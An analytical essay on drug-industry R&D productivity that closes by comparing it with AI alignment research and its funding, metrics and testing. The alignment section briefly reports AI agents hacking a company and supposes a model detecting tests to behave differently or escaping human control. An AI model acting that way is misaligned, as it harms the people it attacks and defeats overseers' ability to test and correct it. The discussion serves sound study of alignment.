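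Companies often merge because they have few promising drugs left, so the merger may not be the cause of low output afterwards. To account for this, *Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009) compared merged companies with others that had looked similarly likely to merge but had not. The merged companies still did worse. *Acquisitions, inventors’ turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) reports that across 27 large mergers, patents fell by 10 to 20 percent within three years and research spending by 5 to 10 percent. A study of 65 mergers by Haucap and colleagues found that patents fell by 30 percent and spending by about 20 percent.

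Those figures suggest fewer patents per dollar, but research spending includes clinical trials, which produce few patents. Ornaghi and Cassi therefore followed individual inventors. After an acquisition, inventors at the acquired company were 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to stop patenting and 12 to 19 points more likely to leave for another laboratory. Those who left produced about 30 percent fewer patents than similar inventors elsewhere. Among those who stayed, output fell mainly for people who did not work with colleagues from the acquiring company. The most productive inventors were affected too, which counts against the idea that buyers were only removing weak research. Patent counts do not measure how many medicines a company develops, but losing experienced scientists is a harm that a valuation of the two pipelines would probably leave out.

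*Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Market* (Comanor and Scherer, 2011) describes another drawback of mergers. When nobody knows which approach will work, several independent teams are more likely to succeed than one. The paper simulates this as throwing darts at a board of 100 hidden prizes, most tiny and a few enormous. When the average prize is worth little more than a throw costs, the best number of throws is between 15 and 40. Large drug companies usually ran about one development programme in each disease area, so a merger of two companies could easily remove an independent attempt.

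If each of two companies has a 20 percent chance of finding a treatment, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36 percent. If they merge and drop one project, the chance falls to 20 percent, but spending halves, so the chance per dollar rises. A portfolio committee that cuts duplicate projects can therefore raise its company's productivity while making patients less likely to get a drug. This example is hypothetical and assumes that the two projects would fail for different reasons.

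*An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (2025) is more favourable to mergers. Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues, who work for an economic consultancy, found that drug projects were more likely to reach the market if another company had acquired their original developer. They think large buyers supply money and expertise that small companies lack.

Part of the difference could arise even if buyers didn't help, because a project has to survive until somebody buys it. In the cost example from the first section, 21 of 100 drugs reach Phase III and 12 win approval. If buyers picked ten of those 21 at random and did nothing to improve them, about 57 percent of the acquired drugs would succeed, against 7 percent of the other 90. The consultants also found that small companies bought by large ones did better than those bought by other small ones. This comparison is fairer,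 but large buyers can also afford the most promising drugs.

### Rankings of large companies

Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity*, compared 16 leading companies from 2001 to 2020. Together they spent $1.54 trillion on research and won approval for 251 drugs, an average of $6.16 billion per drug. Gilead spent the least per drug, at $3.13 billion, followed by Novartis at $3.76 billion. The group's approvals rose from about nine a year in the first decade to nearly 16 in the second. They grew faster than its spending, which is consistent with the industry-wide recovery.

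Gilead's lead is less impressive than it looks. At the group's average cost per drug, Gilead's $40.6 billion of research would have produced between six and seven drugs, but it produced about 13. A company chosen in advance would do that well by luck about one time in 56. With 16 companies, though, the chance that at least one does that well by luck is about one in four.

Gilead was also chosen in hindsight, because the study took the companies with the highest sales in 2020. Between 2001 and 2005 Gilead had earned only $6 billion, against Pfizer's $249 billion, and it joined the leaders because its later drugs succeeded. Similar companies whose drugs failed are missing from the data, a problem known as survivor bias. Munos's comparison of Pfizer with Progenics, a small company, has the same problem. Pfizer spent $60 billion between 2000 and 2008 for nine drugs, and Progenics spent $400 million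 for one. But Munos also reports that about 4,300 biotechnology companies were spending $28 billion a year. If small companies won about 15 of the 21 approvals in 2008, each approval cost them roughly $1.9 billion. That is almost five times the Progenics figure, though still much less than Pfizer's spending per drug.

The drugs are also hard to attribute to individual companies. Of the 251 in the 2023 study, the companies discovered 138 themselves, licensed 56 and acquired 57 by buying other companies before approval. The price of buying a company usually doesn't count as research spending. A company that spends $60 billion on its own laboratories and gets ten drugs therefore appears to pay $6 billion per drug, while one that spends $40 billion on research and $20 billion on acquisitions for ten drugs appears to pay $4 billion. Excluding the bought-in drugs would not solve the problem, because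 deciding what to buy is part of portfolio management. BCG reports that large companies originated 17 of the 20 best-selling drugs in 2003 but only seven in 2023.

Researchers disagree about whether companies choose well when they buy drugs from others. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a 2009 study of more than 3,000 projects, notes that earlier researchers had disagreed about whether licensed drugs succeed more or less often than a company's own.

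Ranking companies by revenue also favors those whose drugs have been on sale longer. Amgen's new drugs earned an average of $15.0 billion each and GlaxoSmithKline's $2.8 billion, a more than fivefold difference. But Amgen's had been on sale for an average of 9.6 years and GlaxoSmithKline's for 4.7, so the difference per year of sales is less than threefold. Schuhmacher and his colleagues recommend managing portfolios according to the value of projects, but their figures don't measure how any of the 16 companies chose its projects.

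### How much a finding of no effect is worth

The larger the effect we expected, the more a study that finds none should change our minds. The table uses the earlier example of a company that averages one approval a year and needs ten in five years to demonstrate an improvement. The last column shows what someone should believe after the company falls short of ten, if they had thought the reform equally likely to have the stated effect or none.

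| True effect of the reform | Expected approvals in five years | Chance of fewer than ten | Belief in the effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 97% | – |
| 10% more drugs | 5.5 | 95% | 49% |
| 50% more drugs | 7.5 | 78% | 44% |
| Twice as many | 10 | 46% | 32% |
| Three times as many | 15 | 7% | 7% |

A disappointing result is strong evidence against a tripling of output, but hardly any evidence against a gain of 10 or even 50 percent. Data from many companies over longer periods would lower the figures in the last column if there were unreformed companies for comparison. Munos's records, like the industry's totals, make it unlikely that any management method multiplied output for decades. But they can't rule out a gain of 25 or 50 percent, which would be worth billions of dollars to a company that spends several billion a year on research.

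Most of these studies also measure things like company size, mergers and the tenure of research leaders, rather than how well companies choose projects. Those things are easy to find in public records, but the accuracy of a committee's rankings is hard to find there. Guedj and Scharfstein came closest to measuring project choice, because they looked at which drugs companies advanced and how those drugs then performed. A company could study its own choices by keeping every project's score from each review and comparing the scores with the later trial results.

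## Companies' own reports of better project decisions

Several large drug companies have reported that they changed how they choose projects and then did much better. AstraZeneca's reported success rate rose almost fivefold and Pfizer's about tenfold. Gains that large should be detectable even though a single company develops few drugs. But most of the figures come from people with a stake in the companies, and no company kept choosing some of its projects the old way for comparison.

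### SmithKline Beecham

In the early 1990s, managers at the drug company SmithKline Beecham divided the research budget using information that came largely from the people running the projects, who were competing for the money (Sharpe and Keelin, 1998, *How SmithKline-Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions*). In 1993 the company began to experiment with ways of making the process less political.

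Under the new process, each team proposed several versions of its project instead of a single plan. Staff used decision trees to estimate an upper and a lower value for each project, and a panel debated the values until everyone was satisfied. An independent group inside the company then proposed a portfolio. According to a summary by R&D Today, this order let the panel discuss the portfolio without reopening arguments about each project's value.

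Suppose that two projects share a budget of $100m:

| Spending on the project | Expected value of project X | Expected value of project Y |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | $180m | $60m |
| $50m | $210m | $180m |
| $80m | $220m | $260m |

If each team submits only a $50m plan, the portfolio is worth $390m. A company that sees every version of the plans will give X $20m and Y $80m, which raises the portfolio's value to $440m. The leader of X can complain that the cut loses $30m of value, but managers can reply that the extra money for Y adds $80m of value. HSTalks' *Using decision analysis to optimise R&D investment*, a lecture on the case, recommends the method partly because project leaders find that reply hard to argue with.

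*Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (2013) puts the rise in the portfolio's expected value at $2.6 billion, for an effort that cost several million dollars. R&D Today reports a projected threefold improvement in return on assets. Both figures are forecasts, and if the company calculated them from the valuations it had used to choose the projects, the optimizer's curse will have inflated them. The 2013 article acknowledges that it is "very difficult" to prove that good portfolio management improves a company's actual results. Still, the analysis probably paid for itself, since even 1 percent of the $2.6 billion would be $26 million, well above what the effort cost.

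### Why failing projects survive

Comparing versions of a project helps only if the estimates are honest, and the people who run a project have reasons to keep it going. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004) quotes Gary Cupit, a Novartis vice-president, as saying "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". The magazine estimates that a drug in trials costs about $30,000 a day, or $11m a year.

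That is a small sum compared with the value of a drug that works. In the worked example from the first section, a drug that has passed Phase II is worth $1,000m, so another year at $11m is worth paying for if it raises the chance of passing by just over one percentage point. Reluctance to stop a weak drug costs much more when the drug goes on to Phase III.

Companies also hold on to projects for reasons that have nothing to do with the drug. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) studied trials that finished late. The delays were unrelated to several measures of a project's quality, so they were little evidence of whether the drug would work. Companies became substantially less likely to stop a project after a delay, even though delays use up patent life and should make a project slightly less attractive. The effect was stronger when the chief executive had personally started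 the project, and when their pay depended more on the share price. The extra commitment also crowded out other investments. This is better evidence than executives' recollections, because the delays come close to a natural experiment.

In *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, a paper from the consultancy IQVIA, Roland and Baker distinguish progression-seeking from truth-seeking. A progression-seeking team designs its experiments and interprets the results so that the project can advance. A truth-seeking team runs the experiment most likely to show that the drug won't work, and runs it early. With a drug for kidney disease, for example, the first team might repeat a mouse study that most compounds pass, while the second might measure whether the drug changes kidney function in a dozen patients.

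*Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) discusses the barriers to "quick-kill" strategies, which aim to make the decision to stop a project earlier. One obvious barrier is that the people with the most to lose from a clear negative result often design the test. But stopping early is useful only if the early test is good, since a poor one will also eliminate drugs that work.

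Companies made the problem worse by rewarding the number of candidates their laboratories delivered. If a laboratory's bonus depends on nominating ten drugs a year and it has only six good ones, it will nominate four weak ones as well, which fail years later in another department's trials. Roland and Baker model two imaginary companies that each get 10 percent of their drugs from Phase I to an application for approval. In one, most failures happen early, and the company spends $2.9 billion per approval. In the other, more failures happen late, and the company spends $3.5 billion. The second company's early research department may still look excellent, because it delivers many drugs and a high share of them pass the first trials.

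### AstraZeneca's five questions

AstraZeneca had roughly this problem. According to Roland and Baker, its projects between 2005 and 2010 tended to do better than the industry average in the early stages and worse in Phases II and III. The company reviewed its small-molecule projects from those years, and *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) groups the main technical causes of success under five headings, each beginning with "right". Scannell and Bosley cite the company's scientists for the point that measuring the quantity of research activity can be counterproductive.

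From 2011 AstraZeneca made these headings the basis of its project decisions. In plain words, a team has to answer five questions:

- **Right target:** how good is the evidence that acting on this target will change the disease?
- **Right tissue:** does enough of the drug reach the part of the body where it has to work?
- **Right safety:** how far apart are the dose that helps and the dose that harms?
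- **Right patient:** who is most likely to benefit, and can a test identify them?
- **Right commercial potential:** will anyone pay for the drug, given the alternatives?

At AstraZeneca, the share of nominated drug candidates that completed Phase III rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016. Roland and Baker add that success improved in every phase and that the company had fewer projects overall. The figures come from AstraZeneca employees who owned shares in the company.

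Hardly any drug could have gone from nomination to the end of Phase III within five years of the reform, so the 19 percent must combine the pass rates of different drugs at different stages. Many of the drugs that finished Phase III in 2012–2016 had entered human trials before AstraZeneca adopted the five questions.

Part of the rise may also come from catching failures sooner. Suppose a company nominates 100 candidates, of which four would succeed. If more thorough testing before nomination eliminates 79 of the 96 that would fail, the success rate rises from 4 percent to 19 percent (four of 21). The company becomes more productive because it saves the cost of developing those 79 compounds, but patients get the same four drugs. AstraZeneca's smaller pipeline suggests that some of its improvement came from dropping failures earlier.

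### Pfizer, Lilly and Chorus

*Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* describes how Pfizer also began with its failures, reviewing 44 programmes that had reached a decision point in Phase II between 2005 and 2009. Reviews at several large companies found that the most common difference between successful and failed projects was the use of biological markers. A marker can show that a drug reaches its target and has the intended effect there, which drug developers call proof of mechanism. Without that proof, a company whose trial fails can't tell whether the target was wrong or the drug, like iniparib, never acted on it.

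In 2011 Pfizer ended 103 programmes, 91 of which had not yet reached proof of concept (the first good sign that a drug works in patients). It also concentrated on fewer disease areas, relied less on small molecules and put more emphasis on the biology of its targets. In *Achieving end-to-end success in the clinic*, Fernando, Menon and colleagues (2022) report that the share of Pfizer's drugs that succeeded in human trials rose from 2 percent in 2010 to 21 percent, against an average of 11 percent for similar companies. They name data-driven decisions as a key reason. Pfizer's *Breaking Industry Standards with Lightspeed* gives a slightly lower rate of 18 percent by the end of 2022.

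Roland and Baker found that most of Pfizer's improvement came in Phase II, and that success in Phase III did not fall as a result. This counts in the company's favour, because if it had merely been letting more weak drugs through Phase II, they would have failed in Phase III.

Lilly reported that its Phase III success rate rose from 17 percent in 2005–2010 to 78 percent in 2014–2018, the most striking of its figures. By the early 2010s the company had adopted principles called Timely Valued Medicines, which favoured fewer candidates with better evidence. Lilly also worked in fewer disease areas and chose particular groups of patients earlier.

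Lilly tried another approach with a unit called Chorus, whose first decade Owens and colleagues described in 2015. Chorus ran small, early trials meant to settle whether a drug worked before the company paid for larger ones. The costs from the first section give an idea of what such a trial could be worth. In that section, 60 drugs enter Phase II and 12 eventually win approval. Suppose each drug first goes through a small $10m trial.

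| Small trial | Drugs entering Phase II | Approvals | Trial costs per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 | $1,052m |
| Passes 90% of the good drugs and 50% of the others | 35 | 10.8 | $924m |
| Passes 50% of both | 30 | 6 | $1,385m |

A reasonably good small trial lowers the cost of an approval by 12 percent, although the company loses one good drug in ten. A small trial that is no better than a coin toss raises the cost by 32 percent, because the company pays for Phase I and then drops half of its good drugs.

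In principle, Lilly could compare the drugs it gave to Chorus with those it developed in the usual way. This would be fairer than comparing the company with its own past, but only if the two groups of drugs started with similar prospects. A company may well send its cheaper or more doubtful drugs to a unit like Chorus.

### How much would have improved anyway

Roland and Baker point out that companies have usually started large reforms only after reaching historical lows. Regression to the mean then makes some recovery likely even if the reform does nothing. A comparison with industry averages gives a rough upper limit on this effect.

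For AstraZeneca and Lilly, the averages come from an industry benchmark in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. Its pass rates for the four steps between a drug's first safety studies and the application for approval are 66, 44, 26 and 72 percent, the last of which covers Phase III. Multiplied together, they come to 5.4 percent. For Pfizer, the average is the 11 percent that its own scientists give for similar companies.

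| Company and measure | Before | Industry average | After | Part of the rise that a return to average would explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca, nomination to end of Phase III | 4% | 5.4% | 19% | 9% |
| Pfizer, Phase I to approval | 2% | 11% | 21% | 47% |
| Lilly, Phase III | 17% | 72% | 78% | 90% |

Lilly's jump is therefore weak evidence that its reforms worked. AstraZeneca's jump is much stronger evidence, because the company started only slightly below the average for that period.

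Luck can also raise a company's success rate above the average. Suppose a company tests 30 new drugs in five years and each has a 10 percent chance of approval. It has about an 18 percent chance of getting at most one approval and about a 7 percent chance of getting six or more. The chance that it gets at most one in one period and six or more in the next, raising its success rate from 3 percent or less to at least 20 percent, is 1.3 percent. But among 14 such companies, the chance that at least one improves this much is about 17 percent, and that company is the one most likely to publish an article about its methods. Roland and Baker's data on 14 unnamed companies show large changes in both directions between 2012–2016 and 2017–2021. Pfizer had about twice as many drugs in trials as this example assumes, so luck is a less plausible explanation for its results.

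All three companies scored slightly below average in an outside comparison. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, divided each company's new drug approvals between 2006 and 2022 by the number of active ingredients it had tested in people.

| Company | Ingredients tested | Approvals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 129 | 17 | 13.2% |
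| Pfizer | 234 | 27 | 11.5% |
| Eli Lilly | 108 | 12 | 11.1% |
| Average of 18 companies | 116 | 15 | 14.3% |

(The average is slightly too high. It includes a rate of 22.8 percent for Amgen, whose 13 approvals from 95 ingredients come to 13.7 percent.)

These figures are compatible with the companies' claims, because the period includes the bad years before the reforms. If half of Pfizer's drugs had succeeded at the old rate of 2 percent and half at the new rate of 21 percent, the overall rate would be 11.5 percent, which is what Schuhmacher and colleagues found. Their method also counts drugs still in trials in 2022 as unsuccessful and leaves out vaccine approvals, which matter to Pfizer. The comparison does show that the three companies' gains were not large enough or early enough to lift them above their rivals over the whole 17 years.

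In their 2023 comparison, Schuhmacher and colleagues put AstraZeneca's research spending at about $30 billion in each five-year period from 2006 to 2020, or roughly $6.1 billion a year. The company averaged one approval a year, so each new drug cost it about as much as the $6.16 billion average for large companies. If its success rate rose nearly fivefold while its spending stayed level, it should eventually win many more approvals, unless it tested far fewer drugs or spent far more on each.

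### What else changed

The reforms coincided with other changes that affect success rates. Pfizer moved from small molecules towards biologics, which have tended to succeed more often. Both companies invested heavily in cancer drugs, and genetic evidence became available for many more targets. AstraZeneca's osimertinib, for example, which the FDA approved in 2015, treats lung cancers with a mutation that makes them resistant to earlier drugs. It fits the "right target" and "right patient" questions well, but other companies were developing drugs against the same mutation without AstraZeneca's framework.

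Not all of these changes support the sceptic's case. Cancer projects had historically failed more often than most, so moving into cancer should have lowered a company's success rate unless its cancer research was also improving. A general trend doesn't explain gains this large either. *The endless frontier?* reports falling attrition across the industry, but its figures for large pharmaceutical companies barely changed between the 2000s and 2010–2013. Something probably did improve at AstraZeneca and Pfizer, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from new procedures.

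Choosing to work on better-understood diseases is itself a portfolio decision, and a company deserves credit for making it early. But a committee in 1995 would have had far fewer genetic findings to choose from.

### Better ranking or better evidence

A company can improve its project decisions by judging the evidence it already has more accurately, or by gathering better evidence. SmithKline Beecham mostly did the first. Its teams thought of more alternatives and its managers valued them more fairly, but the process did not require new experiments.

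AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Chorus mostly did the second. To find out whether a drug reaches the right tissue, someone has to measure its concentration there or build a model good enough to predict it. A committee can't settle that by discussion. AstraZeneca changed how it tested targets, predicted doses and looked for toxicity, and in 2016 it launched a project to sequence two million genomes. The predictive validity model suggests that this kind of spending should bring larger gains than better meetings.

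The effect of the review procedure is hard to separate from the effect of the experiments, because teams have a reason to produce the evidence a committee regularly asks for. Before the reforms, an AstraZeneca team that spent six months checking its target risked missing its quota of candidates, whereas afterwards it needed the result to get its project approved. The procedure may therefore have been essential even though the improvement came from the experiments.

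Ending volume targets adds no evidence, but it removes a reason for scientists to hide or ignore what they already know. It may be the best value of these reforms because it costs almost nothing. Of all the reforms, though, its benefit depends the most on how badly a company was managed before, and a company that never set such targets would gain nothing.

A company could measure the value of better ranking by giving old project files to a new committee without revealing the outcomes. If the new procedure ranked the projects more accurately than the old committee had, using the same evidence, the improvement would come from the procedure. A review of past failures can't test this if the reviewers know which drugs failed, because weak evidence looks much weaker in hindsight.

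### Sales forecasts

Even a committee that knows a drug will work has to estimate how much it will sell. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite a 2013 article by Cha, Rifai and Sarraf, "Pharmaceutical forecasting: throwing darts?", as evidence that forecasts about blockbusters are inaccurate, but they still recommend choosing projects by their commercial value.

This inaccuracy matters more when the projects' forecasts are close. Suppose forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors on different drugs are unrelated. If the forecast is $1.5 billion a year for drug A and $1 billion for drug B, B will outsell A about one time in three. If the forecast for A is ten times that for B, B will outsell A only about one time in 100. So sales forecasts can separate an obesity drug from one for a rare skin disease, but they are of little use for ranking two similar cancer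 drugs.

Better biological evidence doesn't remove this error. Scannell and his co-authors understood the market for stomach-acid drugs well but still wrongly predicted that vonoprazan's class would fail commercially.

### The Chief Dead Drug Officer

In their 2012 paper, Scannell and colleagues doubted that better management would help more than marginally, because they attributed Eroom's law partly to causes managers can't control. AstraZeneca's and Pfizer's figures are the best evidence against this view. If even a third of the reported improvement was real and came from decisions, it would be worth billions of dollars to each company. But most of that gain would probably come from better evidence, as we would expect from the paper's criticism of mass screening.

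The same paper proposed that companies appoint a Chief Dead Drug Officer to explain why drugs fail, with pay that would depend on accurate forecasts. This would give one senior person a reason to seek the truth while everyone else was trying to make progress.

A company could do this by charging the officer a penalty for each forecast, equal to (p − o)². Here p is the forecast probability of success, and o is 1 if the drug succeeds and 0 if it fails. If a drug really has a 20 percent chance, an officer who forecasts 20 percent has an expected penalty of

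0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16.

An officer who forecasts 60 percent to please the project's leader has an expected penalty of 0.32. Under this rule, officers always minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe, whereas a project leader whose bonus depends on reaching Phase III does best by sounding confident.

The company would need many forecasts to learn whether its officer forecasts well. Suppose 35 percent of its drugs pass Phase II, and the officer can sort them into two equal groups, one with a 50 percent chance of passing and the other with a 20 percent chance. That skill would be very useful, but the officer's average penalty would be 0.205, against 0.2275 for someone who forecasts 35 percent every time. Distinguishing the officer from that person at the usual two standard deviations would take nearly 150 forecasts. GlaxoSmithKline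 had 56 drugs in Phase II in 2010, so even one of the largest companies would need more than two full sets of Phase II results.

The forecasts would also become harder to check if managers used them to stop drugs with poor scores. To get around this, the officer could also forecast the results of rival companies' trials, which often become public and don't depend on the officer's advice. But those forecasts would have to rely on published evidence, so they wouldn't show how well the officer used the company's private data.

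## How far the drug industry's experience carries over to alignment research

A drug company may need years of trial results to learn whether its forecasts are any good. An alignment team can run many of its experiments in hours, so it could learn much faster, provided the experiments measure what matters.

Writers on AI safety sometimes compare it with medicine, but published arguments that apply Eroom's law to the field are hard to find. The closest is Holden Karnofsky's *AI safety seems hard to measure*, which likens testing today's models to studying human medicine using only lab mice. Karnofsky's concern is, in effect, predictive validity. Most other parallels between the two fields, including those with the causes of Eroom's law, are untested inferences.

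### Counting results

Eroom's law depends on counting new drugs, which is possible because a regulator approves them one at a time. Alignment research has no comparable unit to count. Researchers produce papers, training methods and benchmark scores, but none of these establishes that a method will keep a very capable system safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI directly. Researchers have to test proxies, such as a model's honesty in an evaluation, and then judge how relevant the results are.

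An approval is an imperfect measure too, but it normally rests on trials in people who have the disease. Alignment research has no equivalent, so its productivity could be halving or doubling every year without showing up on any chart. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares the person-years of effort with those of older projects. It suggests that AI safety is harder than the steam engine was but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and gives a rough guess that the work is 10 to 20 percent done. That guess is too rough for a funder to judge whether this year's grants achieved more than last year's.

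### Whether old solutions keep their value

Alignment methods can be even cheaper than generic drugs, since researchers often publish them and nobody has to wait for a patent to expire. A new method therefore has to be worth the effort of adopting it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) observes that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to add to their existing training and barely reduces a model's general abilities. Developers may keep a free method they already use rather than switch to a slightly better one that requires a new training process, much as buyers choose a generic over a slightly better pill.

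The better-than-the-Beatles problem should hold back alignment research less than it held back drug research, partly because alignment methods may not last. A statin works as well today as it did in 1994, but a method that makes one model honest may fail on a more capable successor. The UK AI Security Institute gives this risk as a reason for setting up its fund. Antibiotics are the closest match among drugs, but resistance to them builds up slowly, while a developer can replace its whole model within months. Alignment researchers also live on grants and salaries, so a free rival method doesn't take away their income.

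### Who sets the standard

No regulator approves alignment methods one by one, and developers largely decide for themselves whether a method is good enough, so tightening rules are unlikely to have raised the cost of alignment research as they did for drugs. But the standard a method must meet still rises as systems become more capable, because their failures can do more damage, and researchers could do better work every year and still fall behind it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

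The lack of a regulator also has a disadvantage. The large trials that drug regulators require are expensive, but they show companies which of their drugs don't work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that teams in mainstream AI seldom repeat each other's experiments and gain little from disproving a published result. It recommends that alignment researchers treat every finding as provisional until other teams have tried hard to disprove it, and that they reward independent verification at least as highly as discovery. This would add some of the expense of drug trials, but it would help researchers learn which findings are wrong.

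### Money and staff

Drug research spending grew by about 8 percent a year above inflation for sixty years, but funding for AI safety has recently grown far faster. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the field's largest philanthropic funder. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone. The figures for 11 funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* total roughly $550m for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another.

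These sums are still small beside the drug industry's. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion. GlaxoSmithKline spent more than that on research in 2010 alone. The philanthropic total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Staff numbers have grown more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time workers, or the equivalent in part-time ones:

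| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, advocacy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 |

The staff count for each organisation is an intuitive guess, made after checking team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. A commenter noticed that updates kept raising the figures for past years, and suggested that the latest count might be 50 to 100 percent too low. The analysis puts the growth of technical staff at 21 percent a year, compared with the 26 percent needed to double in three years. The 21 percent is probably an underestimate, because the analysis assigns each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, which makes the early field look too large.

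At 26 percent a year, staff would grow about 1.6-fold in two years, while Coefficient Giving's commitments grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If its funding is typical, money per researcher rose nearly fourfold. If output depended only on the number of researchers, output per dollar would have fallen as much in two years as in about 17 years of Eroom's law. That estimate is too pessimistic, because grants also pay for computing power and AI systems that do part of the research. But Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Paying the same researchers more may keep them from leaving for an AI company, but it doesn't by itself produce more research.

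Drug and alignment research also get their money from different sources. Drug companies fund research from drug sales, so poor research eventually reduces their budgets. Safety funding depends heavily on the value of AI companies. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, asks how badly a crash would hurt the field. One person he consulted put the chance of a drastic fall (perhaps 80 percent) within two years at 10 percent, if not higher. Alignment budgets could therefore multiply or collapse regardless of the quality of the research, and funders may never face the pressure that falling returns put on drug companies after 2000.

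### How long a test takes

A drug takes about ten and a half years to develop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tried hundreds of ways to correct a model's behaviour, each taking about 30 minutes of training on one chip. That speed would help a committee learn from its own record. The Chief Dead Drug Officer in the earlier example needed nearly 150 Phase II results to show any skill at forecasting. An alignment lab that finished 20 experiments a week would have 150 results in less than eight weeks.

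But a half-hour test is more like a laboratory assay than a Phase III trial. The equivalent of Phase III would be to test a method on systems much more capable than today's, which nobody can do until those systems exist. Drug companies had fast assays in the 1990s, but their success rates in patients did not rise.

### Whether failures appear in time

AI developers can release a system gradually, much as drug companies enlarge their trials in stages, and some of its failures will then appear while people can still correct them. In 2026, for instance, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, helped conduct an independent investigation.

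Rare failures are hard to rule out in either field. A side effect that occurs in 1 in 1,000 patients has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An AI agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has the same chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a failure, yet it would fail about 1,000 times in a million runs. Both calculations assume that the test resembles ordinary use, which is a much riskier assumption for AI because a capable model may detect the test and behave differently.

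Thalidomide caused terrible harm, but doctors could stop prescribing it and Congress could change the law. An AI system that escaped human control might leave people no chance to correct the mistake. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* draws the same contrast between alignment research and research on AI capabilities, where a team whose approach fails can always try another. Alignment researchers can also learn from small failures, but perhaps not from a loss of control.

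### Why management might help more than it did for drugs

Cheap experiments lower the cost of keeping options open. Suppose a funder gives ten teams $200,000 each for a pilot project and then gives $5m each to the two with the best results. It spends $12m, compared with $50m to fund all ten in full. If pilot results correlate at 0.5 with the projects' true value, the chosen two will be about 0.6 standard deviations better than average. Drug companies can do something similar with small trials, but each trial costs millions and takes months or years.

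Alignment is also a young field that lacks some basic routines. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* says that researchers have no common knowledge of which lines of work others have abandoned, or why. Drug companies can look up thousands of failed projects in a commercial database. A shared record of abandoned alignment projects would take few resources and might save people from repeating them. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a staff member called the funder's strategy for technical grants "currently underdeveloped" in late 2025. An organisation at that stage may gain a lot from simple steps, such as writing down forecasts and checking them later.

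Alignment research also has an advantage in funding better tests. A drug company hesitates to improve a disease model because its rivals will benefit, but a charity or government has more reason to fund a better alignment test if every developer can use it. If predictive validity matters as much as Scannell and his colleagues think, this may be the most valuable difference between the two fields.

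### Why it might help less

A drug company's committee eventually learns which of its choices were right. Alignment funders can check a forecast that a method will raise a benchmark score, but they can't yet check a forecast that it will keep a superhuman system honest. They therefore can't estimate the validity of their rankings or correct them for the optimizer's curse. Even a good forecasting record on current models might not carry over to the next generation.

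Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that without a mature science of AI, an organisation can't rely on a bureaucracy to tell real solutions from false ones. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in a 2025 essay that people can evaluate experimental alignment work much as they evaluate other science, but that conceptual work, such as an argument about how a future system would behave, is much harder to evaluate. So management should help most with experiments that have checkable results. A funder that relied on it for all alignment work could favour those experiments merely because they are easier to score.

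Alignment projects can also do harm in a way that drug projects seldom do. A failed drug usually loses the company only the money spent on it. Soares thinks most research on directing AI systems also helps make them more powerful. Ngo (2026) goes further in *What just happened?*, arguing that alignment researchers advanced AI capabilities so much over the past decade that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. If either is right, some successful projects do more harm than good, and a committee that accurately ranked projects by their chance of success could still increase the overall danger.

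### Are researchers working on the wrong problems?

Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most of the field works on tractable problems instead of ones that matter. He compares his colleagues to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when its answers could fool the people checking them. Bob studies debate, in which AIs argue against each other so that a human can judge their claims. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard but has no results to show, and she leaves to work on governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

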